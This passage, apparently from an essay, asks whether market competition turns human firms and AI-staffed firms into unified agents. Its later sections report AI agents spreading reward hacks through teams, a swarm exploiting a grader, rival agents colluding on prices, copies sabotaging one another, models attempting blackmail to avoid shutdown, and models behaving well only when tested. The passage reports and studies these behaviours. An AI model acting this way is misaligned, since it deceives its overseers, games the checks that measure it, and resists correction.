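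Turchin and colleagues' study of how past states grew more complex is of limited help here, because a government with many departments isn't necessarily more coherent than one with few. Each department may form its own view of the dam, and it may be nobody's job to notice that the views conflict.

Dealings between groups might favour coherence more strongly than war does. If Eastbank promises Westbank water in spring and votes the promise down in summer, Westbank will look for another partner. A council that treats its earlier decisions as binding can make promises that outlast the members who voted for them. Towns, guilds and monasteries have left centuries of records of their decisions, and researchers could use these to check whether the groups with the most contradictory decisions lost allies or failed sooner.

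## Whether market competition turns firms into unified agents

Firms should be an easier case than guilds or monasteries because they keep accounts, compete for the same customers, and close in large numbers every year. If competition can turn human groups into unified agents, it has had a good chance to do so among firms.

Many economists have reasoned as though market competition turns firms into unified agents. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that make profits survive, whether or not anyone in them knew how to make a profit. Milton Friedman concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, much as biologists treat a bird as if it chose the best number of eggs. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* objects that theories of business strategy often take for granted whatever process makes firms behave this way.

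### What a firm inherits

In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines do for firms what genes do for organisms. A routine is a settled way for several people to do something together, such as how a bakery turns the day's orders into a schedule for its ovens. As profitable firms grow, more of the industry's output comes from their routines.

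Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, defined routines more precisely. They treat a routine as a capacity, so a bakery still has its routines on Sunday, when nobody is there. A routine also links the different habits of several employees, rather than being one habit they all share. The clerk's order slip prompts the baker to bake, and the baker's full trays prompt the driver to deliver, so anyone who replaces the baker has to learn habits that fit those of the clerk and the driver.

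They call routines replicators, meaning things that get copied, and the firm an interactor, meaning the thing whose success or failure decides how often the copying happens. To test whether something is an interactor, they define p(i,j) as the probability that i expires if j expires. For a firm w, each of its routines r, and any replicator or interactor x outside the firm, they require

p(r,w) ≥ 1 − ε, p(x,w) < ε and p(w,x) < ε

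where ε is a small number. If the bakery goes bankrupt, its way of scheduling the ovens almost certainly disappears, while rival bakeries carry on. The routines must also be parts of the firm that act on the world through it, and the firm's properties must affect how many copies of them there will be. A team inside a firm usually fails the test, because it would break up if the firm did.

Passing the test shows that a firm's routines share a fate, but the routines may not serve a common purpose. If the bakery goes bankrupt, any routine its drivers have for padding their expenses will disappear along with the oven schedule. The employees don't share that fate, and Hodgson and Knudsen exclude employees' habits from the firm's components because people take their habits to their next job.

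Routines may also be less stable than the comparison with genes suggests. Grandinetti's *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication* (2022) describes two opposed schools, one following Nelson and Winter and the other Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland. Feldman and Pentland emphasize that people alter a routine as they carry it out. If people alter it a lot, a firm may not keep the same routine long enough to succeed or fail because of it.

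### From one firm to another

The nearest equivalent to a daughter village is a spin-off, a company founded by former employees of another company in the same industry. The economist Steven Klepper traced the origins of American carmakers and found that spin-offs from leading firms tended to outlast other newcomers, as we would expect if founders brought good routines with them. But Klepper also found that many founders left because they disagreed with their employers, so a spin-off may differ from its parent on the point in dispute. Founders also can't bring routines they never learned. A sales manager, for example, may not know how the factory avoids defects.

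A firm that opens its hundredth shop can copy far more of its practices, since it can send experienced staff and a manual. But this is growth, and it does not add an independent firm to the industry.

Hodgson and Knudsen conclude from research on mergers that an acquired firm's teams and routines seldom survive intact, and that acquisitions go better when the target is small and the buyer replaces its culture. An acquisition is therefore more likely to spread the buyer's routines than to preserve the acquired firm's.

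A worker hired from another firm brings only the part of a routine that he knows. A baker who joins a rival still knows how to bake, but nobody there fills in the order slips the way that used to prompt him. According to Hodgson and Knudsen, successful transfers usually combine written instructions with a lot of personal contact, and the receiving firm has to be flexible enough to accommodate the new routine.

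General Motors learned how hard imitation can be after 1984, when it and Toyota reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture. They rehired most of the old workforce, which had a terrible record. Within a few years the plant was making cars about as well as Toyota's plants in Japan. The workers were largely the same, so the difference lay mainly in how they worked together. GM's managers could visit whenever they liked, yet the company struggled for years to reproduce the results elsewhere. Visitors could easily copy the cord that let any worker stop the assembly line, but the cord is of little use in a plant where supervisors get into trouble whenever the line stops.

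Copying can fail even inside one company. Gabriel Szulanski studied 122 transfers of good practices within eight companies. Lack of motivation was a smaller obstacle than he had expected. More often, the recipients couldn't absorb the practice, or nobody knew exactly why it worked.

These failures help selection by keeping firms different from one another. But they also make it hard for an industry to build up a complicated set of routines, because each new firm has to rediscover much of what people in earlier firms knew.

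Practices that are easy to copy may spread even if they harm the firms that use them. Suppose a fashionable bonus scheme raises a firm's risk of closing from 8% to 10% a year, and one more firm copies it each year for every twenty that use it. The scheme gains more firms by imitation than it loses through the extra closures, so it keeps spreading.

### How strong is selection among firms?

Roughly 8% of American firms close in a typical year, according to government statistics, and about half of new business premises close within five years. At a steady 8% a year, 88% of firms would be gone after 25 years. Among the New Guinea peoples in Soltis and colleagues' study, the median rate of group extinction was about 17% over a similar period. Selection therefore has far more opportunity to act among firms, although some firms close only because their owner retires.

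Closures alone would still spread a routine slowly. Suppose a routine cuts the yearly risk of closing from 8% to 6%, and new firms take up routines in proportion to how common they are among the survivors. The ratio of firms with the routine to firms without it then grows by a factor of 0.94/0.92, or about 1.022, each year. The calculation used earlier for the New Guinea clans gives the time needed to go from 10% of firms to 90%:

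ln 81 / ln 1.022 ≈ 200 years

If firms with the routine also grow 3% a year faster, the same increase in their share of the industry's output takes about 86 years. Few industries stay the same for that long. When a practice has spread through an industry in a decade, imitation or deliberate reform probably caused most of the spread.

Productivity is a more direct measure. The economist Chad Syverson found that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. A plant that is ahead one year is usually still ahead the next, and newer American statistics show no sign that the gaps are closing.

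Productive plants survive more often and grow faster, so selection does occur, but it leaves many poor performers in business. In a study of plants that made simple products such as concrete and ice, Syverson and two colleagues found that demand for a plant's output mattered more for its survival than its efficiency did. An inefficient concrete plant can last a long time if it is the only one near a growing town.

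An experiment in India shows that firms can survive for a long time without useful routines. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave textile plants near Mumbai free advice on practices such as recording breakdowns and tracking stock. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. Factories elsewhere had used these practices for decades, but many of the Indian owners hadn't heard of them or doubted that they would be profitable. Tariffs limited foreign competition, and better-run rivals grew slowly because owners trusted only relatives to manage their mills. The number of men in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than its management quality did.

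The way firms recruit may also lead them away from maximizing profit. *Generalized Darwinism, the Nature of Selection, and Market Efficiency* compares the way firms and employees choose each other with sexual selection, which can favour traits that are wasteful for survival. A firm might keep an expensive laboratory to attract the researchers it wants, and then hire researchers who want to keep the laboratory. The chapter treats this as a reason to reject Friedman's inference that if markets are efficient, firms maximize profit.

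### The manager who hides a loss

Firms compete with each other, but the people inside them compete as well. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a chapter of *Evolutionary Dynamics of Organizations* (1994) that selection among individuals and among small work groups undermines selection among firms.

According to Heylighen and Campbell (1995) in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, selection for efficient firms would require many firms to compete in the same market, with little movement of staff between them. Executives who did move would have to be hired based on how well their old company had done. In practice, an executive can become known for a bold reform and leave for a better job before anyone finds out whether the reform worked.

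*Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that market profits and losses go to the firm, and individuals generally get only what its accounting and incentives pass on. A branch manager's promotion therefore depends on the loss that appears in the accounts. If he hides a loss of two million for two years and is promoted after one, the loss appears under his successor.

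Suppose that managers who hide losses are 1.5 times as likely to be promoted as those who report them, and that promotions come every two years. If hiders are 10% of managers at the start, they will be 46% after ten years. Suppose also that half the firms in the industry have good auditors, and that 8% of these firms close each year, compared with 12% of the rest. Over the same ten years, the share of surviving firms with good auditors rises only from 50% to 61%. These numbers are invented, but promotions are usually much more frequent than bankruptcies.

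Barings, a British bank founded in 1762, is the best-known real case. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid his losses in an obscure account and reported large profits. His superiors gave him bonuses and more money to trade with. By February 1995 the hidden losses had reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed. Selection among firms eventually removed the bad arrangement, but only by removing the whole bank, including any good routines that nobody rescued. By then, the executives who had rewarded Leeson had enjoyed years of good results.

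A work group can hide a loss better than one person can. Heylighen and Campbell say that people who work face to face tend to treat customers, other divisions and distant managers as outsiders, and that they cover up for one another and feel morally right doing so. At Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and endoscopes, a small circle of executives passed the secret of old investment losses from one president to the next. When a new chief executive, Michael Woodford, asked about suspicious payments in 2011, the board dismissed him. Olympus survived the scandal and still leads the world in endoscopes. Loyalty seems to have helped keep the secret there, although Heylighen and Campbell had suggested that rituals of company loyalty might give Japanese firms an advantage.

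Managers can also select on the firm's behalf. In *Selection-based Learning*, Henderson and Stern contrast theories in which managers choose which products and technologies to keep with theories in which market competition determines which firms survive. They regard the two processes as tightly interwoven. A manager who closes weak branches is doing something like what Muir did when he selected among cages of hens, except that branch staff can falsify the results they are judged on.

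Firms can make hiding harder with audits, or by delaying bonuses until the results of a decision are in. Heylighen and Campbell favour holding a whole work group responsible for defective products, since its members know who does careless work. This may stop them from covering up for one another, but it also gives the group a stronger reason to hide defects from everyone else. Sharing rewards across the whole firm instead gives each worker only a weak incentive. If a firm with 1,000 employees shares half its profits equally among them, a worker who saves it 100 euros gets five cents of that saving.

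### Competition and trust among workers

Campbell's argument would be weaker if competition between firms made their employees more cooperative. *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) tests whether it does, using survey answers on whether most people can be trusted.

The first comparison covered 614 American workers in different industries. Workers were about 1.9 percentage points more likely to be trusting in industries where the fifty largest firms' share of sales was 10 percentage points lower. Industries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that competition makes workers more trusting.

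Their next, stronger comparison used American states, which loosened their banking rules at different times from the 1970s on. These reforms made credit easier to get and led more firms to open and close. Trust hardly changed for three years after a state's reform, then began to rise. Joseph Henrich, who helped develop the theory of cultural group selection, reports in ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021) that trust was more than 12 points higher after about a decade.

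Francois and colleagues then used German surveys that followed the same people from 2003 to 2013. They measured an industry's concentration by summing the squares of its firms' market shares, which gives 0.33 for three equal firms and 0.25 for four. A worker who moved from an industry at 0.33 to one at 0.25 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be trusting, though the plausible range runs from less than 1 point to about 7. People who moved to less competitive industries tended to become less trusting, and higher pay didn't explain the pattern.

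In the laboratory experiment, participants in Paris played in anonymous pairs, and each person received 10 euros per round. Whatever a pair paid into its common pool grew by half, and the two then shared it equally, so each euro paid in returned only 75 cents to the giver. In the competitive version, a pair got its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Everyone changed partners and rivals after each of the 19 rounds.

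Without competition, the median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell below 1. With competition, it started a little under 5 and soon rose above 6, where it stayed until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of participants in the competitive version said others could be trusted, compared with 51% in the version without competition.

The rules of the game largely explain the higher contributions. If all four players put in 10 euros, each gets 15. A player who puts in 9 instead makes the pair lose and ends up with 1. So someone who cares only about money should contribute everything if the others do. *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, which reports a similar experiment, also concludes that competition between groups aligns individual and group interests, even when the groups change every round.

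The Paris experiment involved no selection between groups, because no pair went out of business or founded another pair. Competition worked by changing the payoffs. The German workers also changed within a few years of moving. They may have encountered cooperative practices that had spread because less cooperative firms failed, but managers under pressure could have introduced the same practices on purpose. In the university news release *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), Francois says that employers who can't get such cooperation are likely to be out-competed. That is plausible, but the survey data don't track which individual firms failed.

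The experiment also shows why people can become more trusting without sharing a goal. Generous rivals raised people's trust just as much as generous partners did, although a rival's generosity could cost them money. The players seem to have learned that people in general can be trusted. An employee who learns the same lesson may work better with colleagues and customers without caring any more about the firm's profits. The employee may also be quicker to believe a friend who says that a hidden loss will soon be recovered.

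The effect of competition also depends on who competes with whom. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game. When members of a group competed with each other, they trusted more but were less trustworthy. *The crisis we are not naming* claims more broadly that competition corrodes trust, and its examples include workplaces that grade employees against one another. This can be true even if Francois and colleagues are right, because a firm with strong rivals need not make its own staff compete. A firm that does could lose much of the cooperation that outside pressure would otherwise produce.

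### What law, ownership and contract supply

Most firms act as units in many ways. They sign contracts, keep to budgets and carry out plans that take years. By List and Pettit's standard, many of them are group agents. But a new company, like the governor's relief committee, can do all this before competition has had time to select among firms.

Hodgson and Knudsen trace part of a firm's cohesion to its status as a single legal person. Customers and suppliers have contracts with the firm, not with its teams. The law also gives the firm a board whose decisions bind members who voted against them, and usually requires one set of accounts as the official record of what the firm owns and owes. An electricity company with no competitors has these features too, so a firm can have them without market competition.

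A firm's goal is determined mostly by its owners. Suppose a family runs a bakery to provide jobs for its children and then sells it to an investment fund. The bakery may have a new goal within a week, even though its routines, staff and rivals are the same. If selection had given the bakery its original goal, a change of owner shouldn't replace that goal so quickly.

The employment contract lets people work towards a goal that they don't share. A baker follows the schedule because he wants his wages, and he can leave if another bakery offers more. Limited liability protects shareholders from losing more than they invested. These arrangements make large firms possible, but they also make the fate of a firm's members depend less on the fate of the firm.

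Selection may partly explain the legal forms themselves, if countries that allowed limited companies grew richer and others copied them. But that would make company law an adaptation of countries, if of anything, and each new firm would still get its unity from existing law.

Competition probably improves coordination within firms. When Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed 732 manufacturers in America and Europe, they found better management on average where competition was stronger. Their measure of good management included monitoring, clear targets and rewards for performance. The link could arise because the worst firms failed, because managers worked harder for fear of failure, or both. But targets and rewards also tempt managers to hide losses, so a firm can become better coordinated without its members' aims becoming more aligned.

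The evidence supports the claim that competition spreads useful practices among firms, though more slowly and less completely than Friedman's argument requires. Some routines may be group adaptations, most plausibly in industries where many spin-offs have inherited them from successful parent firms. There is little sign that selection has given firms goals of their own. A firm's owners, its board's decisions and the way it pays its managers are better predictors of what it will do than the number of competitors it has outlived.

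## Why copyable AI staff change the conditions

Human firms fall short of being superorganisms partly because managers have their own careers, founders take only part of a routine with them to a new company, and nobody can copy a successful team. AI agents are software, so a firm that employs them instead of people might meet conditions that human groups have never met.

### Workers who accept deletion

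Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made this argument about whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts with productivity. An employer could save an emulation when she is most rested and alert, run a copy from that file for each short task, then delete the copy and give the hardware to a fresh one. If she averages 6 units an hour over a normal day and produces 10 at her peak, this raises output by two thirds. Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. All of this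 depends on the copies accepting deletion, since a copy that wanted to go on living would try to escape.

The same methods would produce trustworthy staff. Copies start with the motives of the saved original, so the employer can test some of them with staged temptations, inspect their software, and then make any number of copies of a version that passed. Because experience might later change a copy's values, each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one.

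Some people might accept deletion because they believe they would survive as a copy. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even an emulation who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another, because she values them equally.

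Competition then favors self-sacrificing lineages. If copying is cheap, the number of workers grows until wages barely cover hardware rent. Suppose hardware costs 10 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns 10. A self-sacrificing lineage that produces 12 can offer 11 for the hardware, which is more than workers who look after themselves can afford. A country could forbid such lineages, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that allowed them. He concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate unless a worldwide authority controlled the competition.

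### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that shared values cost more than Shulman assumes and achieve less. He says that successful systems in both biology and business often have strong loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. A mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, so if copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change too. Finding and correcting the differences could be expensive.

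Going back to a single original sacrifices specialized skill. Suppose one copy has spent years on contracts and another on engines, and each scores 95 at its own work, while the best all-rounder scores 80 at both. There may be no way to merge the two specialists into one mind. An employer who uses only short-lived copies of one version gets 80 at both kinds of work and loses whatever the specialists would have discovered.

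Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can't cover its own expenses. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

The two disagree less about what daily life would be like than about what would sustain it. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies that face deletion after a short task, and whole teams are usually copied together. Hanson also grants that workers copied from one highly trained original would find it easier to agree on values, but he denies that this would extend to whole civilizations. His objection seems strong at that scale, but a firm of 1,000 copies is small enough for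 his concession to apply.

### From emulations to language models

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but companies already run many copies of language models as agents, and several of Shulman's premises also apply to them. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. A developer can test one version thousands of times. An agent can also start every task from the same saved state, although keeping notes between tasks can cause its behavior to drift.

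Shared motives carry over less well from emulations to language models. An emulation would keep the loyalties it formed over a lifetime in every job, whereas a few lines of instructions can give two copies of a language model opposite goals. Tests are also less conclusive if a model can recognize them and behave well only while being tested.

Whether AI staff would accept deletion is also uncertain. Language models have no evolved fear of death, but they learn from the writing of people who have one. In some experiments, models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since reported substantial progress against such behaviour in the original tests. An owner can delete an instance without its agreement, so acceptance matters mainly for agents that can resist.

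The labour market is the premise that fails most clearly. Shulman's self-concerned workers lose because they can't pay for their hardware. Today's agents earn no wages and rent no hardware, so developers and customers decide which models run. That could change with the "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose in *How to Count AIs*. Humans would own the corporation, AI agents would manage it, and it would have its own property, including computing power. A corporation that ran out of money could no longer run the agents that manage it, which would bring back something like Shulman's competition, with firms in place of workers.

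The table compares a human firm with two kinds of AI-staffed firm. The entries for AI firms are inferences from how the software works, and there is no long record of competition between such firms to test them against.

| Condition | Human firm | AI firm that rents a common model | AI firm that trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are alike | no | yes, but rivals' staff are just as similar | yes, and rivals' staff differ |
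| Members can't gain at one another's expense | only in part | possible, if the owner resets copies and rewards them for the firm's results | the same |
| New firms inherit the whole organization | poorly | closely, while the developer keeps the model available | closely |
| The firm reaches coherent decisions | with a suitable procedure | with a suitable procedure | with a suitable procedure |

### A thousand copies, and a thousand more next door

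Suppose that Alder and Birch, rival firms that arrange freight, each run on 1,000 copies of the same rented model. Any two agents have identical weights, whether they work at the same firm or at different firms.

A customer now offers a contract worth 100, which will go to Birch unless Alder spends 10 on winning it. If each copy wants copies of itself to prosper, the contract is worth 100 to them wherever it goes, and spending 10 to move it would be wasteful. If each copy wants its own employer to succeed, Alder gains 90 by competing, and the copies at Birch will compete just as hard to keep the contract. If the copies want the freight to arrive on time, they will prefer whichever firm does the job better.

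In all three cases the 2,000 agents share their motives, but only the second motive makes them loyal to their firms. Even that loyalty depends on an instruction that names the employer, so an agent moved from Alder to Birch will work against its old colleagues once the name is changed.

A shared model could also make it easier for rivals to stop competing. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents playing rival sellers soon agreed on minimum prices. But each seller was pursuing its own profit, which is reason enough to collude, so the result isn't evidence of loyalty among copies.

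Competition between Alder and Birch can't improve the model they share, since there is only one version of it. Suppose instead that there are four firms of 1,000 agents each. Two use model M and two use model N, and one firm in each pair divides up the work better. Over a year, the two better-organized firms grow to 1,200 agents each and the others stay the same size. The share of agents working under the better organization rises from 50% to 54.5%, while the share using M stays at exactly half. Selection among these firms acts on their instructions, stored memories and divisions of labour, because these distinguish the successful firms from the others.

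Now suppose Alder trains its own model and Birch keeps the rented one. Copies that favour their own kind have a reason to win the contract for Alder, since Birch's agents are no longer their kind. Alder can also train its model to pursue Alder's aims directly. Because the firms' weights now differ, competition between the firms can favour one set of weights over the other. If Alder founds new firms with the same model, they inherit its weights.

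Loyalty to copies can still conflict with loyalty to the firm. Suppose Birch offers to license Alder's model and run 2,000 copies of it. Alder would lose its advantage and might have to close, but there would be at least twice as many copies as before. Agents that cared only about their own kind should welcome the offer. The theorem that lets biologists treat a clonal group as maximizing its own success doesn't remove this problem, because it defines success by the descendants a group leaves, and a model's copies can work for anyone.

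### How identical copies come into conflict

Arbel and colleagues give the example of a user who asks one copy of a model to book a flight to Istanbul and another copy to book one to Copenhagen. Both copies might accept either booking, or they might compete for the user's money. Whether copies cooperate also depends on whether their goals refer to themselves. A copy whose goal is for the user to get help can leave the work to another copy, but if its goal is to be the one who helps, it has to compete with the others. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory programming tasks on the same machine, the copies often sabotaged one another.

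Different rewards can have the same effect inside a firm. Suppose an order at Alder costs 80 to carry out and brings in 100 if the customer pays. One copy works in sales and is scored on the number of orders, while another works in credit control and is scored on unpaid bills. The sales copy will accept a customer who has a 30% chance of not paying, which loses the firm 10 on average. The credit copy will reject a customer who has a 5% chance of not paying, which gives up an average profit of 15. Inspecting the two copies' weights would not reveal this conflict.

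Human firms have this problem too, but they can't solve it as easily. An employer who stops paying a salesman by the order has to persuade him to stay, whereas Alder's owner can score both copies on expected profit and restart them the same afternoon. If every copy also returns to the same saved state after each task, no copy can gain a lasting advantage over another, much like sterile workers in an insect colony. This is probably the biggest difference between AI staff and human staff, because no known human group has removed competition so completely.

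A firm that always resets its agents can't learn from their experience. Shulman proposes comparing many copies and using the best as the template for the next generation, but this brings back selection inside the firm. In the earlier example, managers who hid losses needed five rounds of promotions over ten years to fill nearly half the posts. A firm that chose new templates every day by a score that agents could inflate would get the same result in five working days. So the firm has to choose between keeping its agents the same and improving them, unless it can measure improvement in a way the agents can't fake.

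### Copying a whole firm

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best corporations don't clone themselves until every business descends from them. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. Patel thinks automated firms could copy individual staff, then teams that work well together, and eventually the whole organization. He gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

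The argument is convincing for the software. Computers can copy a million files and check that every one is correct, whereas settlers may forget parts of a water system. An AI firm can also copy both its baker and its clerk, along with the order slips that pass between them, while a human baker who changes firms leaves the clerk behind.

A firm also has things that aren't files, such as its customers, licences, warehouses and reputation. A copy of Alder in another country would start with detailed memories of Alder's customers but no customers of its own. If a firm rents its model, the developer can replace that model with a newer version. Every firm that uses it may then change on the same day, without any having outcompeted another.

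Faster copying doesn't speed up every part of selection either. If it takes a year of trading to find out whether a new version of a firm is better, twenty rounds of selection take twenty years. A firm could test new versions of itself in a simulated market overnight, but it would then be selecting for success in the simulation. Patel himself says that internal planning needs profits and losses as a slower outside check.

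Copying may also leave fewer firms to compete. Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger, since they can copy a capable team instead of paying another company for its services. If Alder opens 100 copies of itself under one owner, it has grown the way a chain of shops does. The copies become separate trials of Alder's organization only if they can change and fail independently. Since software is easy to copy in pieces, rivals may copy only Alder's scheduling system, which would then be the thing that reproduces.

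### One manager, or a thousand votes

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents, with representations and motives distinct from those of their members. Such firms might arise by design or through markets for AI services. One reason to take this seriously is that an AI chief executive might in some sense talk to every employee. The firm would then need fewer layers of managers than a human firm, so there would be fewer places for reports to go wrong.

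Copies might also agree more easily and so avoid the contradictory majorities that trouble committees, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time, whereas three copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time. If the firm gives the copies different information, they may disagree usefully, but then it needs a procedure for combining their views, just as a village council does. Genewein and colleagues note that human groups benefit from specialists in ways that uniform groups can't, but leave open how far copies with different instructions could provide the same benefits.

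Arbel and colleagues propose a simpler procedure in which one AI manager would hold a digital key to the corporation and grant other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The manager would share wide powers only with agents whose goals it trusted, because a disloyal agent could waste the firm's resources. Managers who chose badly would bankrupt their firms, so Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving corporations to pursue coherent goals.

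The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Careful permissions could make a firm coherent on its first day, though its goals would be the manager's, just as the goals of a village with a headman are the headman's. The second half assumes that markets remove badly organized firms. Arbel and colleagues say this already happens to human firms, but it happens slowly, as it did among the textile mills near Mumbai. Selection might work faster among AI firms if they had little money in reserve and could lose it in an afternoon.

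A firm might also acquire goals that neither its manager nor its owner chose. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they steadily shift users' political views. They also suggest that agents which come to depend on one another might protect the group's survival, even if none of them would protect its own. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of such goals among advanced agents speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no examples of collective agency in such groups.

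Their standard is that a group has a goal if assuming the goal helps predict what the group does. The bots might not pass a demanding version of it. Suppose political posts stopped holding users' attention. If the bots then promoted sport instead, the political shift would have been a side effect of pursuing engagement. If they found a new way to keep shifting opinions, the group would be acting as though it had a political goal.

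### Owners, courts and developers

An Econlib reviewer of Hanson's book objected that emulations as obedient as robots wouldn't form clans, because they would belong to their human owners' teams. This objection fits today's agents better than emulations. If Alder's owner sells the firm, the buyer can give all 1,000 agents a new goal within minutes, and because they share weights, all of them will be equally ready to pursue it.

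But the owner has to know what the agents are doing. Patel argues that copies of one chief executive would have no private interests that conflict with the firm's. He adds that the knowledge gap between executives and shareholders would widen, because the executives would know nearly everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

The law could give AI managers a reason to keep order. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, anything an agent did with the corporation's credentials would count as the corporation's act, and the manager couldn't avoid a penalty by blaming one agent. This works only if those in control care about what the firm will own later. A copy that expects to be reset tonight may not care about a fine next year, unless its training or instructions make it care. The law also has to deal with firms that cooperate too well. Anto and Vazquez,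 in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found that a form of oversight that lowered one model's prices to the competitive level left another model's prices above it.

Developers may have more influence than owners or courts, because they shape the agents before any firm employs them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values, and Anthropic says it directly shapes the model's behaviour. If a developer trains a model never to hide losses, the agents at both Alder and Birch should be less likely to hide them, without either firm having to collapse first, as Barings did. A flaw in the training would reach both firms just as quickly.

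This puts the developer in a position like Muir's with his hens. A developer that scores each agent separately may favour agents that do well by making their teammates do worse. Scoring whole teams would be closer to how Muir selected whole cages, although a team of agents, unlike a cage of hens, might learn to deceive whoever scores it.

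## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

A hen in Muir's experiment could improve her cage's record only by laying well and leaving her cage mates alone. AI agents can also improve a record by cheating, and they learn to cheat from one another.

### Cheating inside a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

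Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record also cheated.

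The AI reviewer marked the cheat as rejected but left it in the record, where any agent could learn how it worked. Honeybees handle cheating better, since policing workers destroy the offending egg. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if the cheat had not yet been labelled as accepted. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% cheated despite a warning, because the cheat had already passed the check.

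These results bear on two of the conditions that AI firms might meet more easily than human firms. Agents with identical weights still behaved differently, mostly because of what they had read. Resetting them reduced cheating. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

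Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But nobody cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

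No group in these experiments could grow, fail or found another group, so the cheating spread without selection between groups. Suppose a firm sells code written by such a team. If its customers run better tests than the team does, cheating will lose the firm contracts, but it can spread through the team before any customer complains. If the customers rely on the same faulty test, cheating will win the firm contracts. Cheating would then be a group-beneficial trait but not a group adaptation, because it would have spread through the team whether or not it won contracts.

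Something close to the second case has already happened. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open math problems. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the swarm had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but gave in to competitive pressure. A developer who ranked whole swarms by their scores, as Muir ranked whole cages, would have ranked this one first.

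### A consultancy that ignores objections

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Unlike the DeepMind agents, which were exploiting a grader, these teams were doing what a client had asked for.

Ten jobs were consulting briefs based on American enforcement cases, such as a plan to raise the profits of a regional bank. The other two were software projects. One team had to write a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views. The other had to write a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

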